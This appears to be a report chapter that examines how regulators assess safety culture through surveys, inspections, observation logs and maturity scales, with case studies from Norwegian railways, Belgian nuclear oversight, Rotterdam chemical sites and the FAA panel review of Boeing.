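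One platform can't settle the matter, so Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) repeated the exercise in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, using survey results from before three serious near-disasters on Norwegian installations. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year before. The trends over time were so small that managers would probably not have acted on them. The paper calls the results inconclusive, which is fair with three cases. It would also help to know how many installations scored just as badly and had no incident, because a low score is not much use as a warning if it is common on those installations too.

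### High scores on the Norwegian railways

A survey can also miss a problem that staff know about. In 2010 the Norwegian National Rail Administration, which ran the country's tracks, brought in the consultancy DNV to assess its safety culture, and DNV repeated the assessment in 2011. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) reports that 74% of those surveyed replied the first time and nearly 80% the second. DNV also did more than 200 interviews over the two years.

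On the questionnaire, employees gave the organisation high marks for reporting. In interviews they explained that they reported broken equipment, but not their own mistakes or those of colleagues. They thought reporting a colleague was disloyal and were afraid of what would happen to anyone they reported. As a result, the organisation could not learn from these mistakes. Both sets of answers could be sincere, since someone who always reports a faulty signal may well consider that good reporting.

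All the items on the managers' questionnaire concerned safety, but only some contained the word "safety". Managers gave high marks on the items that used it and lower, more varied marks on the rest. When the consultants asked why, a typical answer was that the word set off "organisational reflexes" and that people thought harder about the other questions. In interviews, some staff assumed that an organisation with so many rules must be safe. As the team was finishing its first round, empty freight wagons rolled from a shunting yard down to Oslo's harbour and killed three people.

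The administration responded to the criticism by holding a one-day safety workshop for every employee and working hard on reporting and on learning from incidents. In 2011 its scores rose on nearly every dimension. Rolfsen did not believe that the culture had changed. Apart from some managers, the people interviewed struggled to name anything they now did differently. Recorded incidents had increased sharply, but mainly because the organisation had started combining several sources in one database. Scores for learning had risen no more than the others, although much of the effort had gone into learning. He concluded that staff had noticed their managers paying attention to safety and had rated everything higher.

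He works for DNV, which sells such assessments, so his employer stands to benefit from his advice never to rely on questionnaires alone. Another team might also have interpreted the interviews differently. But neither concern easily explains why managers volunteered that they had answered by reflex.

### Non-response, fear and coaching

The people who don't reply to a survey may differ from those who do. In the nuclear study, 52% didn't reply. At that response rate, if those who replied averaged 4 out of 5 and the others would have averaged 3, the average for everyone would be about 3.5. The error could go either way, since angry people may be keener than contented ones to fill in a form. Researchers can check whether each department is properly represented, as the nuclear team did, but they can't check what the people who didn't reply think.

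Some staff stay silent because they fear that a manager will identify them. Leaving out names doesn't remove the risk. The nuclear survey asked for each person's plant and work group, and about 3% of respondents worked in chemistry, which comes to one or two people at an average plant. A company can hide results for such small groups, but it then loses the answers of a few people who might know about a serious problem.

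It matters who runs the survey. When the consultancy, by then called DNV GL, assessed its own safety culture in 2015, an outside organisation handled the questionnaire and 72% of staff replied. Perry, Hannevik and Grøndahl (2016), in *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture*, report that colleagues then invited 269 employees to interviews and only 54, or 20%, took part. Fear can't explain the whole difference, because many were away or didn't want to be interviewed in English, and an hour's interview takes more effort than a questionnaire. But Perry et al. thought some employees might have been reluctant to speak openly to a colleague.

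The problem gets worse once scores have consequences. Suppose the regulator announces extra inspections for any workshop scoring below 3.5. The manager of a workshop scoring 2.7 could repair relations with his staff, which might take years. Or, without asking anyone to lie, he could remind them before the survey that inspections cause delays and that delays cost everyone their bonus. The regulator would struggle to detect this, because coached staff and contented staff produce the same scores. Bonuses already discourage some people from reporting injuries, and penalties tied to a survey would probably discourage honest answers in much the same way.

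A company could also improve its score by renumbering the questionnaire's rating scale. *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training* (Cram, 2015) describes an experiment in which people rated how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, more than a third placed themselves at the midpoint or below. On a scale from −5 to 5 with the same two end labels, only 13% did. The experiment was not about safety, but a company that can choose its own scale could presumably gain as much from renumbering it as from a year of real improvement.

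### What surveys are still good for

These objections mostly apply to treating a survey score as a final judgement. Surveys are more useful for deciding where to look, because most of the biases affect every site and partly cancel out when sites are compared. If the company's three workshops answer the same questions in the same month, and one scores 2.7 while the others score above 4, an inspector with a day to spare knows which one to visit. DNV GL used its survey this way, choosing interviewees from the regions with the lowest and highest scores. Outside reviewers of Boeing also read staff surveys alongside their interviews.

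Comparisons between ranks and groups can be just as useful. If managers score 4.6 on whether people can stop a job and technicians 2.5, the managers may not know what is going on. *Health, Safety and Environment Culture in the Petroleum Industry in Norway* found that onshore workers in one company were more satisfied than offshore workers with every aspect of the organisation and working environment. Part of such a gap may come from the work itself, since shifts on a platform are hard however good the managers are. Someone still has to ask the staff why their scores differ.

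A survey can also track change if its questions stay the same, but Kvalheim (2017) points out that researchers seldom repeat identical measures over long periods. One exception is the offshore survey run by Norway's petroleum regulator, which collected answers from 51,803 respondents between 2001 and 2013, according to *The hexagonal safety climate structure* (2015). In the United States, a contractor at a government nuclear site gave staff the same survey in 2017 and 2020. EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide* (2023), written by a group of such contractors, reports significant improvement in several categories and describes how the contractor compared the results with its performance records.

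The Norwegian railway results suggest that a regulator should look at which scores change. If the company stopped docking bonuses at the troubled workshop, she would expect a larger share of technicians there to say they can halt a job without being penalised, but their views of their training and equipment to change little. If every score rose by the same amount, she should ask what the manager had told the technicians before they filled in the questionnaire.

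## How inspectors judge culture by interview and observation

An inspector who visits the workshop that scored 2.7 can ask about things a questionnaire leaves out. She can ask the night shift what happened the last time someone stopped a job, and compare their account with the supervisor's and with the log. Her difficulty is turning these remarks and her own impressions into a judgement that a colleague would share and the company would accept.

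### Inspecting on a "gut-feeling"

Svensson (2010), in *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*, interviewed 13 inspectors at a European civil aviation authority and found that they had no standard method for assessing safety culture. They thought an authority should not regulate culture because it was too complex, but most said they assessed it. They did this during ordinary inspections, without questionnaires or prepared questions, and wrote no separate report on it.

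One inspector deliberately never asked a company how its safety culture was. Another started from a real event and asked staff whether management had told them about it, and how. Inspectors also followed a single safety report through the company, asking who had dealt with it, whether the person who filed it had heard back, and whether anyone had protected that person. They questioned managers and then checked the answers with pilots and other staff. One inspector said that "if there is nothing upstairs, there is usually nothing downstairs", and thought the managers' attitude mattered most.

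The inspectors used the idea of culture mainly to explore informal practice and work out why a formal system was failing. For example, if a company's staff filed hardly any reports, the inspectors wanted to know whether fear of blame was the reason. Some called their judgement a "gut-feeling", and one said there was no other tool. A gut feeling is a reasonable guide to where to look next, but it can't support a penalty. The inspectors could issue a formal finding only where a company had broken a rule, so they raised their other concerns in conversation.

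The inspectors disagreed about whether they had enough time. Some visits lasted only a few hours, others a day or two. Suppose that a fifth of the technicians at a large site have lost pay for halting a job and would all say so in private. An inspector who interviews five technicians picked at random has a 67% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8⁵), and interviewing ten raises the chance to 89%. If the manager picks the technicians, the chance may be close to zero.

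Svensson doubted that the inspectors reached Schein's deepest layer, the assumptions that people no longer notice. Schein recommended bringing together groups of ten to fifteen people and asking them what lay behind their habits. He also thought that people would be candid only if they expected to gain from it, which is hard for an inspector to arrange when the inspector's authority can withdraw the company's certificate. The inspectors said that companies usually enjoyed these discussions, but Svensson interviewed only the inspectors, and companies have good reason to appear positive in front of their regulator.

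### Four grades for a reporting channel

European aviation inspectors now have a common guide, the *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It divides a company's safety management system into items and sets out four grades for each. An item is "present" if the company has documented it, "suitable" if it fits the company's size, complexity and risks, "operating" if people use it and it produces an output, and "effective" if it achieves its purpose and improves safety.

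The table uses a channel for reporting hazards and mistakes as an example of how the evidence must change from one grade to the next. The middle column gives EASA's tests in shortened form, and the right-hand column adds one way to check each.

| Grade | What has to be true of the channel | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has a confidential system, with named responsibilities and deadlines | Read the manual |
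| Suitable | Staff can reach it and use it easily, and contractors can raise problems too | Try to file a report from the hangar floor |
| Operating | Staff file reports, trained people investigate them, and the reporters hear back | Follow several reports from start to finish |
| Effective | Staff trust the channel, and their reports influence what managers decide | Interview staff in private, then trace a decision back to a report |

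An inspector can judge the first grade and part of the second from the manual. The third requires records and a few conversations. Documents are not enough for the fourth, which depends partly on whether staff say they trust the system. Suppose the workshop received 40 reports last year and closed every one on time. The channel is clearly operating. But if all 40 are about broken lamps and worn tools, and nobody has reported a mistake of their own, staff may be using the channel without trusting it, as they did on the Norwegian railways.

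SM ICG (2025), guidance from a group of aviation authorities that includes EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists people's reports of their own errors among the things to look for. It also pairs each main question for managers with one for the workforce, so an inspector can ask both groups whether staff report safety issues and compare the answers.

Inspectors can apply the grades in stages, over several visits. Before a new company gets its certificate, every process must be present and suitable. The inspector can check much of this at a desk, although EASA also suggests interviewing managers and some staff on site. By the end of the first round of inspections after the company starts work, every process should be operating. The processes may become effective later, and the authority keeps returning to check whether they have.

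Inspectors have the least power to enforce the "effective" grade, which depends most on culture. If a process isn't operating, an inspector should issue a finding, which obliges the company to act. If it is operating but not effective, EASA tells her to make an observation, which is only a suggestion, unless the company has repeatedly ignored signs of trouble or done nothing to improve. The authority can instead reward a company by inspecting it less often if all its processes are operating and it is effective at finding hazards, controlling risks, managing change and monitoring its own compliance.

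EASA warns inspectors not to use the guide as a checklist, and says that it doesn't fully evaluate safety culture. It is also wary of scores, which may encourage the wrong behaviour. An authority that insists on scoring should give much more weight to "effective" than to the grades below it, and should not set a pass mark. But this weighting can rank an airline that doesn't use half its processes above one that uses them all. Suppose two airlines have ten processes each. At the first, all ten are operating. At the second, five are effective and five are only suitable, meaning that nobody uses them yet. If the four grades earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, both airlines score 30. If they earn 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first scores 40 and the second 50.

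Managers can sometimes coach staff to meet the criteria for even the top grade, "effective". On a sheet for companies that design aircraft, EASA gives communication of the safety policy that grade when people across the organisation know the policy and can describe their obligations under it. A manager could probably prepare staff to do this in an afternoon.

### Bel V's running record

An inspector on a single visit sees a company on one day, when everyone knows she is there. Bel V, the technical body that inspects nuclear sites for the Belgian regulator, tries to get a longer view by keeping a log, which *Safety Culture Oversight* (Bernard, 2018) describes. After an inspection, a meeting, a phone call or any other contact with a licensee (a company licensed to run a nuclear site), an inspector can record an observation, of good practice or bad, on a spreadsheet. The inspector notes the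 date, place and subject, describes what happened and in what circumstances, links the observation to one or more of the IAEA's attributes of safety culture, and explains the link.

During one inspection, an alarm went off in a control room. The operator cleared it without checking the card that explains the alarm, and told the inspector that maintenance work had set it off. The inspector looked into it and found that the work did not explain the alarm. Bernard calls this confirmation bias, the habit of looking for information that fits what one already believes. An ordinary inspection report might have left the episode out.

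Other observations are harder to interpret. One manager walked round a plant after working hours, found gaps in the work and told the team about them. That looks like commitment, but it could also mean the manager was never there during the day. Bernard uses this example to argue that an inspector should describe what happened before judging it. Similarly, an inspector who finds that people have ignored a procedure should ask whether they were careless, badly trained, or stuck with a procedure that doesn't suit the job.

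A coordinator then sorts the observations into four groups. Management system covers procedures and how departments work together, and leadership covers what managers say and do. Human performance covers how people carry out the work, and learning covers whether the site reports problems and corrects them. The coordinator looks for early signs of trouble every quarter and for deeper patterns over one or more years. Each year Bel V writes an assessment and discusses a summary of it with the licensee.

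Bernard applied the method to a nuclear power plant that had repeatedly broken its operating limits, for instance by carrying out tests late. Bel V had 199 observations from three years. Some were favourable. Senior managers were involved in improving safety, and the plant was good at finding the technical causes of events. But managers tended to appear on the plant floor only when something had gone wrong. Staff often neglected procedures and followed old habits, and the plant's corrective actions often changed little. Bernard's single explanation for these findings was that, without managers around, the rules had lost their meaning, people had stopped feeling responsible for the work, and the plant had become less able to improve.

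That is plausible, and similar findings had come up in several assessments. Still, 199 observations in three years is little more than one a week, and they came from wherever inspectors happened to be. Inspectors probably spent more of their time where they already suspected problems. Bernard accepts that such work can generalise from too few findings or reflect the observer's own specialism. He also expects the conclusions about a plant to fit together, but people are good at making a consistent story out of ambiguous notes. A second analyst could check this by sorting the same 199 observations without seeing the first set of conclusions. Bernard does not report such a test, but the log makes one possible because it keeps what inspectors saw separate from later interpretations.

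The log took some effort to establish. Bernard (2016), in *Lessons Learned from a Five-year Evaluation of the Belgian Safety Culture Oversight Process*, says that Bel V's process dates from 2010 and that observing culture "is not a natural approach for engineers". After reviewing its work in 2012, the regulator added a written procedure, an observation guide and the coordinator's post. It intended the log to identify problems that someone should deal with, not to give a complete picture of a site's culture.

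### Team assessments and how deep to go

A fuller picture requires a team. IAEA's *ISCA review mission* describes the agency's independent safety culture assessments, in which a team combines interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, documents and observation. Comparing such sources to see whether they agree is called triangulation. The team builds an "image" of the organisation's culture and compares it with the agency's safety standards and its list of the characteristics of a strong safety culture. It discusses its findings with senior managers throughout and delivers a detailed report soon afterwards. The US nuclear regulator's inspectors use a similar mix of methods.

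The team describes the culture before judging it, because an assessor who judges first can miss why a good practice happens. Suppose the technicians at one workshop stop unsafe jobs, but only when a particular supervisor is on duty, because she argues with the managers until they pay the bonus. An assessor working from a list of good characteristics might ask whether people stop unsafe work, find that they do, and tick the box. Asking first how stoppages happen would show that the practice depends on one person, who might retire next year.

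Triangulation is most useful when the sources disagree. If 85% of technicians agree on a questionnaire that they can halt a job, but a focus group of eight can't think of anyone who has, the team should find out why rather than settle on a figure in between. Perhaps nothing dangerous has happened lately, or perhaps the technicians were describing the policy rather than what they would do. When the sources agree, they are weaker evidence than independent sources would be, because the same people fill in the questionnaire, attend the focus group and tidy the workshop before the observers arrive.

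A team also needs an agreed description of a good safety culture. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that nuclear organisations had been using several sets of guidelines with similar aims but different structures, which made culture harder to assess. The IAEA began harmonising them in 2016.

All this takes time, so a regulator has to decide how deep to go. Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, already audited railway companies' safety management systems and wanted to know what an assessment of culture would add. Reiman and Pajunen, in *Safety Culture and Safety Management Systems*, compared the EU rail agency's requirements for such systems with its model of safety culture and found no major contradictions, but some overlap. They sorted the elements of the culture model into four levels:

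- Systems and processes, such as roles and resources, which are nearly the same as the requirements for a management system.
- Practices and leadership, such as communication, which indicate how the company puts the system into effect.
- Attitudes and beliefs, such as whether people question things and understand the risks of their work.
- Values and assumptions, the deepest level.

Assessing the first two levels would mostly repeat Traficom's existing audits, so Reiman and Pajunen recommended concentrating on attitudes and beliefs. They suggested combining short interviews with either a study of documents or joining an already scheduled audit. They advised against studying values and assumptions except in unusual circumstances, such as after seriously concerning incidents, because it is so demanding. Covering the rest of the model still took more than 40 interview questions, too many for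 most assessments.

They gave Traficom notes on what to listen for in the answers. One indirect question is what kind of person the company considers an ideal worker, and what kind it considers difficult. If the difficult worker is the one who keeps halting jobs, the inspector has learned something a direct question might not have revealed. Another is which conditions are bad for safety but have lasted so long that people have learned to live with them.

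Reiman and Pajunen also use documents, including records of promotion, pay and discipline, which indicate what behaviour a company expects from its staff. In the workshop, an assessor following this approach would go straight to the bonus formula. Their work was theoretical, though, and Traficom planned to try the interviews on its own experts and managers before using them at a railway company.

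### Maturity scales and the Rotterdam companies

A regulator with dozens of sites usually wants to rank them, and can use a maturity scale to do so. The best-known scale comes from Hearts and Minds, a programme originally developed for Shell. At the lowest of its five levels, a "pathological" company cares mainly about not getting caught. A "reactive" company acts after accidents, a "calculative" one relies on its systems and paperwork, a "proactive" one looks for problems before they cause harm, and in a "generative" one safety is part of how everyone works. RM3, the Risk Management Maturity Model used by Britain's rail regulator, also has five levels, from "ad hoc" to "excellence", but it grades how well a company manages risk as a whole.

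DCMR, the environmental regulator for the Rotterdam area, has tried two ways of grading culture. In 2012 Odfjell, a large storage company there, temporarily shut down its terminal after years of poor safety, even though it had a certified environmental management system. DCMR then asked the Dutch research organisation TNO to score the safety culture of 14 companies. *Experiences of a Regulatory Agency with Safety Culture Assessment* (van Steen, Post and colleagues, 2016) reports that two researchers spent two days at each company, mostly interviewing employees at all levels. They scored each company on 14 dimensions, based mainly on the Hearts and Minds ladder, and combined the scores into a figure from 1 (pathological) to 5 (generative).

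The companies scored between 2.5 and 4.0. Chemical companies averaged 3.9, refineries 3.7, tank terminals 3.3, and storage and transhipment companies 2.8. TNO judged that nine of the 14 had a good safety culture, three had a few weak points and two fell short. DCMR decided to supervise those two more closely. Two researchers spent two days at each company, a total of 56 researcher-days, not counting analysis or writing. Van Steen and colleagues, who work for DCMR, conclude that it is possible to tell companies with good and weak cultures apart. The scores did differ, but the paper does not compare them with the companies' leaks or accidents.

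DCMR then designed its own lighter assessment and added it to regular inspections. A safety expert first reads the results of earlier inspections, then interviews senior managers, safety staff, a shift supervisor and an operator, in that order, to see whether the managers' message reaches the shop floor. The questions include whether operators may stop production in an emergency and whether anyone has done so. The expert assesses the culture, presents the results to the company, and tells the inspector which parts of the management system to check next time. DCMR does not use its inspectors for the interviews, because they know less about culture and their job is to enforce rules.

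DCMR insists that this is an assessment and not a measurement, but it still gives each company a colour rating. A green company has a culture programme, training at every level, and an evaluation of the results. An orange one has started a programme that has not reached everyone. A red one has no programme and no plans for one, is satisfied with things as they are, and has a weak safety management system. In 2015 DCMR added yellow for companies that had not started a programme but were willing to. Of the 32 companies it visited in 2014 and 2015, 5 were green, 17 orange, 5 yellow and 5 red.

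These colours mostly show whether a company has a culture programme. A firm without one could not get a green, even if its workers routinely halted unsafe jobs. A firm could get a green without changing its bonuses if it bought a programme from a consultant, trained everybody and evaluated the results. The colours suit DCMR's aim of persuading companies to start programmes, but they are a poor guide to the culture itself. Van Steen and colleagues also report that most companies seemed open to suggestions, but DCMR had chosen companies partly for that reason. It also selected five smaller-risk companies outside the EU's Seveso rules on major chemical hazards, and three of them refused to take part because no law required it.

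*Safety culture, leadership and enforcement*, by Allford, Wood and colleagues, reports on an online survey of 252 people, mostly regulators and operators of hazardous sites, carried out before a 2015 workshop for European inspectors. Only 46% had heard of the Hearts and Minds ladder. Respondents generally found it clear and useful, but their most common criticism was that it treated a whole site as having one culture, when the same site can have excellent groups and mediocre ones. Placing the whole site on one rung would hide an unhappy night shift, just as an average survey score does. Some respondents also pointed out that people may behave differently in an emergency or under pressure. An inspector who visits on a quiet day won't see that behaviour.

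### Whether two assessors would agree

Guldenmund asked whether a second researcher would reach the same account. That question applies to all these methods, and the TNO study came closest to answering it. Its two researchers assessed each company independently before settling on a final score, but Van Steen and colleagues don't report how much the independent assessments differed. Even close agreement would have left some doubt, because the researchers had worked at each company over the same two days, and separate visits by two teams would be a harder test.

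The raw percentage of agreement can overstate how consistent assessors are, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. DCMR's 20 grades from 2015 were 15% green, 50% orange, 25% yellow and 10% red. Two assessors who assigned colours at random in those proportions would still agree on about 35% of companies (0.15² + 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.10²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two real assessors agreed on 14 of the 20 companies, or 70%, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.345)/(1 − 0.345), or about 0.54.

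Disagreement between assessors also matters when each company has only one. To help choose which companies to visit, DCMR used a national ranking in which Dutch inspectors had scored the companies they normally dealt with, using general knowledge rather than a special visit. All the inspectors had been trained in Hearts and Minds. But a strict inspector might still give 2 to a company that a lenient colleague would have given 4, and the ranking doesn't show whether a low score is due to the company or the inspector. Having two inspectors score some of the same companies would show how large the problem was.

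Training should reduce such differences. EASA wants assessors to understand how management systems work, learn different assessment techniques, practise on the job before they qualify, and compare notes with colleagues. It does not recommend a particular number of assessors or days, because these depend on the company. SM ICG's *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* covers inspectors' abilities, including risk management and systems thinking (seeing how the parts of an organisation affect one another). An engineer who is good at finding technical faults may still need to learn interviewing skills, such as waiting through a silence.

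A regulator can also get more agreement between assessors by asking easier questions. Two assessors will nearly always agree on whether a company has a culture programme, but much less often on whether its staff trust its management. So a regulator that fears appeals, or wants its inspectors to be consistent, has a reason to return to questions it can settle from documents. Its grades may then become more consistent while revealing less about culture.

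Agreement on the grade matters less if the assessor's main task is to describe the culture. One inspector might put the workshop on the second rung and another on the third, while both report that technicians lose money when they halt a job. The manager can change the bonus formula without knowing which rung is right. A regulator that wants to penalise the company for falling below a certain rung needs to know, and would have to defend its judgement to people who could hire their own assessor.

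## Boeing: an accepted safety management system and what staff said

In 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, accepted the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft business. That year Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety processes, including whether they fostered a safety culture. The reviewers read the company's documents and questioned its staff, so they could compare what Boeing had written with what its employees knew and believed.

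### How the FAA came to accept the system

In a 2009 FAA consultation, Boeing said it preferred companies to adopt safety management systems voluntarily rather than under a rule. The reviewers' report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, quotes Boeing as embracing the principles but expecting the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be "small". In 2015 Boeing promised to introduce a system as part of a settlement with the FAA. That year the FAA made the systems compulsory for certain airlines but not for manufacturers, and in 2017 it set up a voluntary programme for manufacturers.

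Two crashes of the new 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's board then set up a permanent safety committee. Boeing also launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, and began extending its safety management system to the whole company. In 2020 the FAA accepted the commercial aircraft division's system, confirming that it met the intent of the airline rule, an industry standard and the international standards.

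An FAA inspector who had advised Boeing on the system later explained the decision to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), he said that Boeing had established the necessary processes and procedures, and that the FAA had seen staff carry them out. That would put the system between "present" and "operating" on the European inspectors' scale. No rule required Boeing to have the system, and the FAA did no surveillance of it. Most of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not yet received any training in such systems.

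### How the panel worked

The panel had 24 members and first met in March 2023. They included specialists from NASA, the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, and Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the second crash. They divided the work between three teams:

- The documents team analysed more than 100 policies and procedures. Boeing gave the panel over 4,000 pages in all.
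- The survey team read the results of seven staff surveys, run by Boeing and by the unions that represent its machinists and engineers, and sorted the responses into positive and negative.
- The interview team held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each over 11 weeks. The Boeing staff worked at six sites and ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member. The total also includes FAA employees.

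The teams met regularly to compare what they had found, and in February 2024 the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations, with no dissents.

Boeing had some control over the evidence. Its two contacts handled every request, and the company arranged the interview logistics. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The briefings might only have explained their rights, but could also have made them more careful. Some panel members thought staff treated the interview as an audit. If so, the interviews probably made Boeing look better than it was. The panel members had also signed non-disclosure agreements, which kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report and prevented them from using assistants to search the documents. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the panel's conclusions against the documents.

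Other weaknesses in the panel's review could have worked against Boeing. The interview team wrote its criteria for judging the answers after the interviews, when it already knew what people had said. The findings refer to "many" or "some" employees without giving numbers. The panel also left it to Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so some findings mean only that Boeing had not proved a claim, which is weaker than finding the claim false. The panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative and recommended that Boeing hire outside professionals to assess its culture periodically.

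### What staff knew about the system

The FAA panel found that the procedures for Boeing's safety management system reflected the international and FAA frameworks. But the manuals mainly set out the duties of people with specific safety management jobs, and most other employees had to infer their part from documents on general conduct. Many staff did not know what the system was for or how it worked. The panel thought the documents had been written to comply with the regulators' requirements, which would explain why a regulator found them easier to follow than a mechanic did.

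The documents also kept changing. Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023, and the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". Staff at all levels doubted that the safety management system would last. Boeing had told them that the new system would not disrupt the older safety processes, so the two ran side by side, and the panel could not tell which measurements belonged to each.

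Most interviewees were unsure what terms such as "just culture" meant. This is weaker evidence of a poor safety culture than it sounds, because a mechanic can report every loose bolt without knowing the term, and some employees described everyday practices that fitted the idea. It is more worrying that people did not know which reporting channel to use, because that could stop a warning from reaching anyone.

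Boeing trained all its employees in its safety management system every year from 2021 to 2023. The first course was academic, the second more personal and the third built around scenarios, which the panel considered real progress. But Boeing measured only how many people completed the training, not whether they could do anything differently afterwards. If all 100 mechanics in a building completed a course on when to fill in a form and 60 of them still got it wrong, Boeing's measure would show 100% completion.

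### Reporting and retaliation

Boeing's safety management documents named Speak Up, a reporting channel that had existed since 2019, as a preferred way to report. In interviews, staff doubted that it would keep them anonymous, and they often did not hear what had happened to a report. They preferred to tell their managers, which may be a good sign, since people don't usually take bad news to a manager they fear. But managers did not consistently enter these reports into the safety management system, so the same problem could come up in several buildings without anyone making the connection.

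The panel also learned that the manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might investigate that employee's report. Some employees hesitated to report for this reason, even though Boeing's policy promised that nobody would suffer for reporting.

The problem was more serious for the roughly 1,000 Boeing employees who act for the FAA. The agency delegates some of its work to them, such as approving designs and inspecting parts, under an arrangement called an organization designation authorization. They must act independently of Boeing in this work, although Boeing pays them. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect them better, and the panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and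 still reported to the old ones, despite what they called the "on paper" change. This is a small example of decoupling, although the written procedures had not been updated to match the new structure either.

When the panel asked for figures showing whether these protections worked, Boeing supplied none. The panel concluded that the company was not monitoring them.

De Luis described the wider pattern to senators in April 2024. In the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), he says that employees hear that safety is the first priority but see that this holds only while production targets are met. He had a personal reason to be angry with Boeing, but he also pointed out that Brian West, the company's finance chief, had recently told investors much the same thing. West had said that for years Boeing put moving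 aircraft through the factory ahead of "getting it done right". Companies rarely volunteer such admissions to investors, although after a well-publicised accident they may also help to restore confidence.

### Safety as the "highest priority"

In its safety policy of April 2022, Boeing said "we make safety our top priority". The panel compared this with the formula for executives' annual bonuses, in which operational performance had a weight of 15% and product safety made up a third of that, or 5 percentage points. The company paid out 116% of the target that year, so product safety accounted for about 4% of the award (5/116).

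The 4% is small for a top priority, but safety was linked to pay in other ways too. The board's safety committee was consulted on individual executives' safety performance, and since 2020 the board had been able to take back bonuses after serious safety violations. The only safety condition on executives' long-term awards was that they complete the safety management training. The 4% applies only to 2022, and the panel noted that the formula may have changed the following year.

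In 2020 Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to have a safety management system, including a code of ethics which makes clear that safety is "the organization's highest priority". The FAA put those words into its proposed rule in January 2023. That August, Boeing changed its policy to say that "safety is our foundation". The panel said that "regulating the operational execution of the phrase may be challenging".

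An inspector can easily check that the code contains the sentence, but it is much harder to say what would violate it. Taken literally, it would forbid Boeing from ever delivering an aircraft, since one more inspection might always find something. In practice, the company has to decide how much delay a given risk justifies, and the sentence doesn't help with that. It also doesn't help an inspector judge whether 4% of a bonus is too little or whether 20% would be enough.

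### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a 737 MAX 9, about six minutes after it took off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, filled an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. The four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upwards were all missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months earlier.

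The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) dates the mistake to September 2023. On the 18th, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed the plug's bolts and opened it so that others could repair rivets next to it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created the record. The next day, when none of the workers who specialised in the job were on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. The plug moved up by a fraction of an inch on each flight until it came free.

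More paperwork might have prevented this accident, because an inspector would have checked for the bolts if someone had created a removal record. The problem was the instructions for creating one, which ran to more than 50 pages, linked to other instructions, and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than where it was required. Boeing had revised them substantially 11 times in ten years. A vice president told the NTSB that when people failed to follow the instructions, the company added text to clarify them, and they became more and more complex.

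Boeing had plenty of warning about the instructions. Between 2018 and 2023 they came up in 16 compliance issues with the FAA, nine of which Boeing disclosed itself. From 2020 the company also sent 12 alerts about removing parts, mostly reminding staff what documentation they needed. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instructions between January 2019 and April 2024, though some of these may date from after the accident. So at least some staff used the channel despite their doubts about it. In Reason's terms, Boeing had part of a reporting culture, but it was failing to learn from the reports.

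In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, Boeing used its safety management system to start a risk assessment of the parts-removal instructions, but it had not finished the assessment by the time of the accident. The NTSB concluded that the voluntary system was inadequate, lacked formal FAA oversight and had not identified the risk in advance. NTSB staff said that the system had been in place for only two years when Boeing built the aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The accident is therefore better evidence against treating an accepted system as finished than against safety management systems in general.

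In the year to September 2023, the FAA completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, without specifically mentioning the parts-removal instructions in any of them. Several inspectors knew the instructions had a history of problems. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time, and it destroyed its records of violations five years after closing a case, which made a recurring fault harder to spot. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". They are easier to see in hindsight, but 16 compliance issues is a lot for one set of instructions.

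### How much the accident confirms

The blowout does not prove that the panel was right about Boeing's culture. De Luis told the senators that the missing bolts had not really come as a surprise, but the panel published its report seven weeks after the accident and wrote that Boeing's quality problems had "amplified" its concerns, so the report did not predict the accident. None of its findings dealt with removing parts. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its factory workers, and a company can give poor instructions without having a poor safety culture.

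Still, the two investigations overlap. The panel had found that safety documents were too complicated for the people who needed them and that nobody tested the training. The NTSB found the same faults in the instructions for removing parts. It also concluded that, to succeed, Boeing's new system would need accurate and continuing data about the company's safety culture, and it asked the FAA to set up another independent review of that culture.

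Neither investigation can show how unusual Boeing was. Congress ordered the review because of the two crashes, and defined the aircraft to be covered in a way that left the panel only Boeing to examine. A panel that held 250 interviews at a manufacturer with a clean record might also find staff who couldn't explain the safety management system or who distrusted the reporting portal. If most manufacturers have the same gap between their manuals and what staff say, that gap can't explain why Boeing had the accidents. To find out, someone would have to ask staff at several manufacturers the same questions, preferably before anyone knew which would have the next accident.

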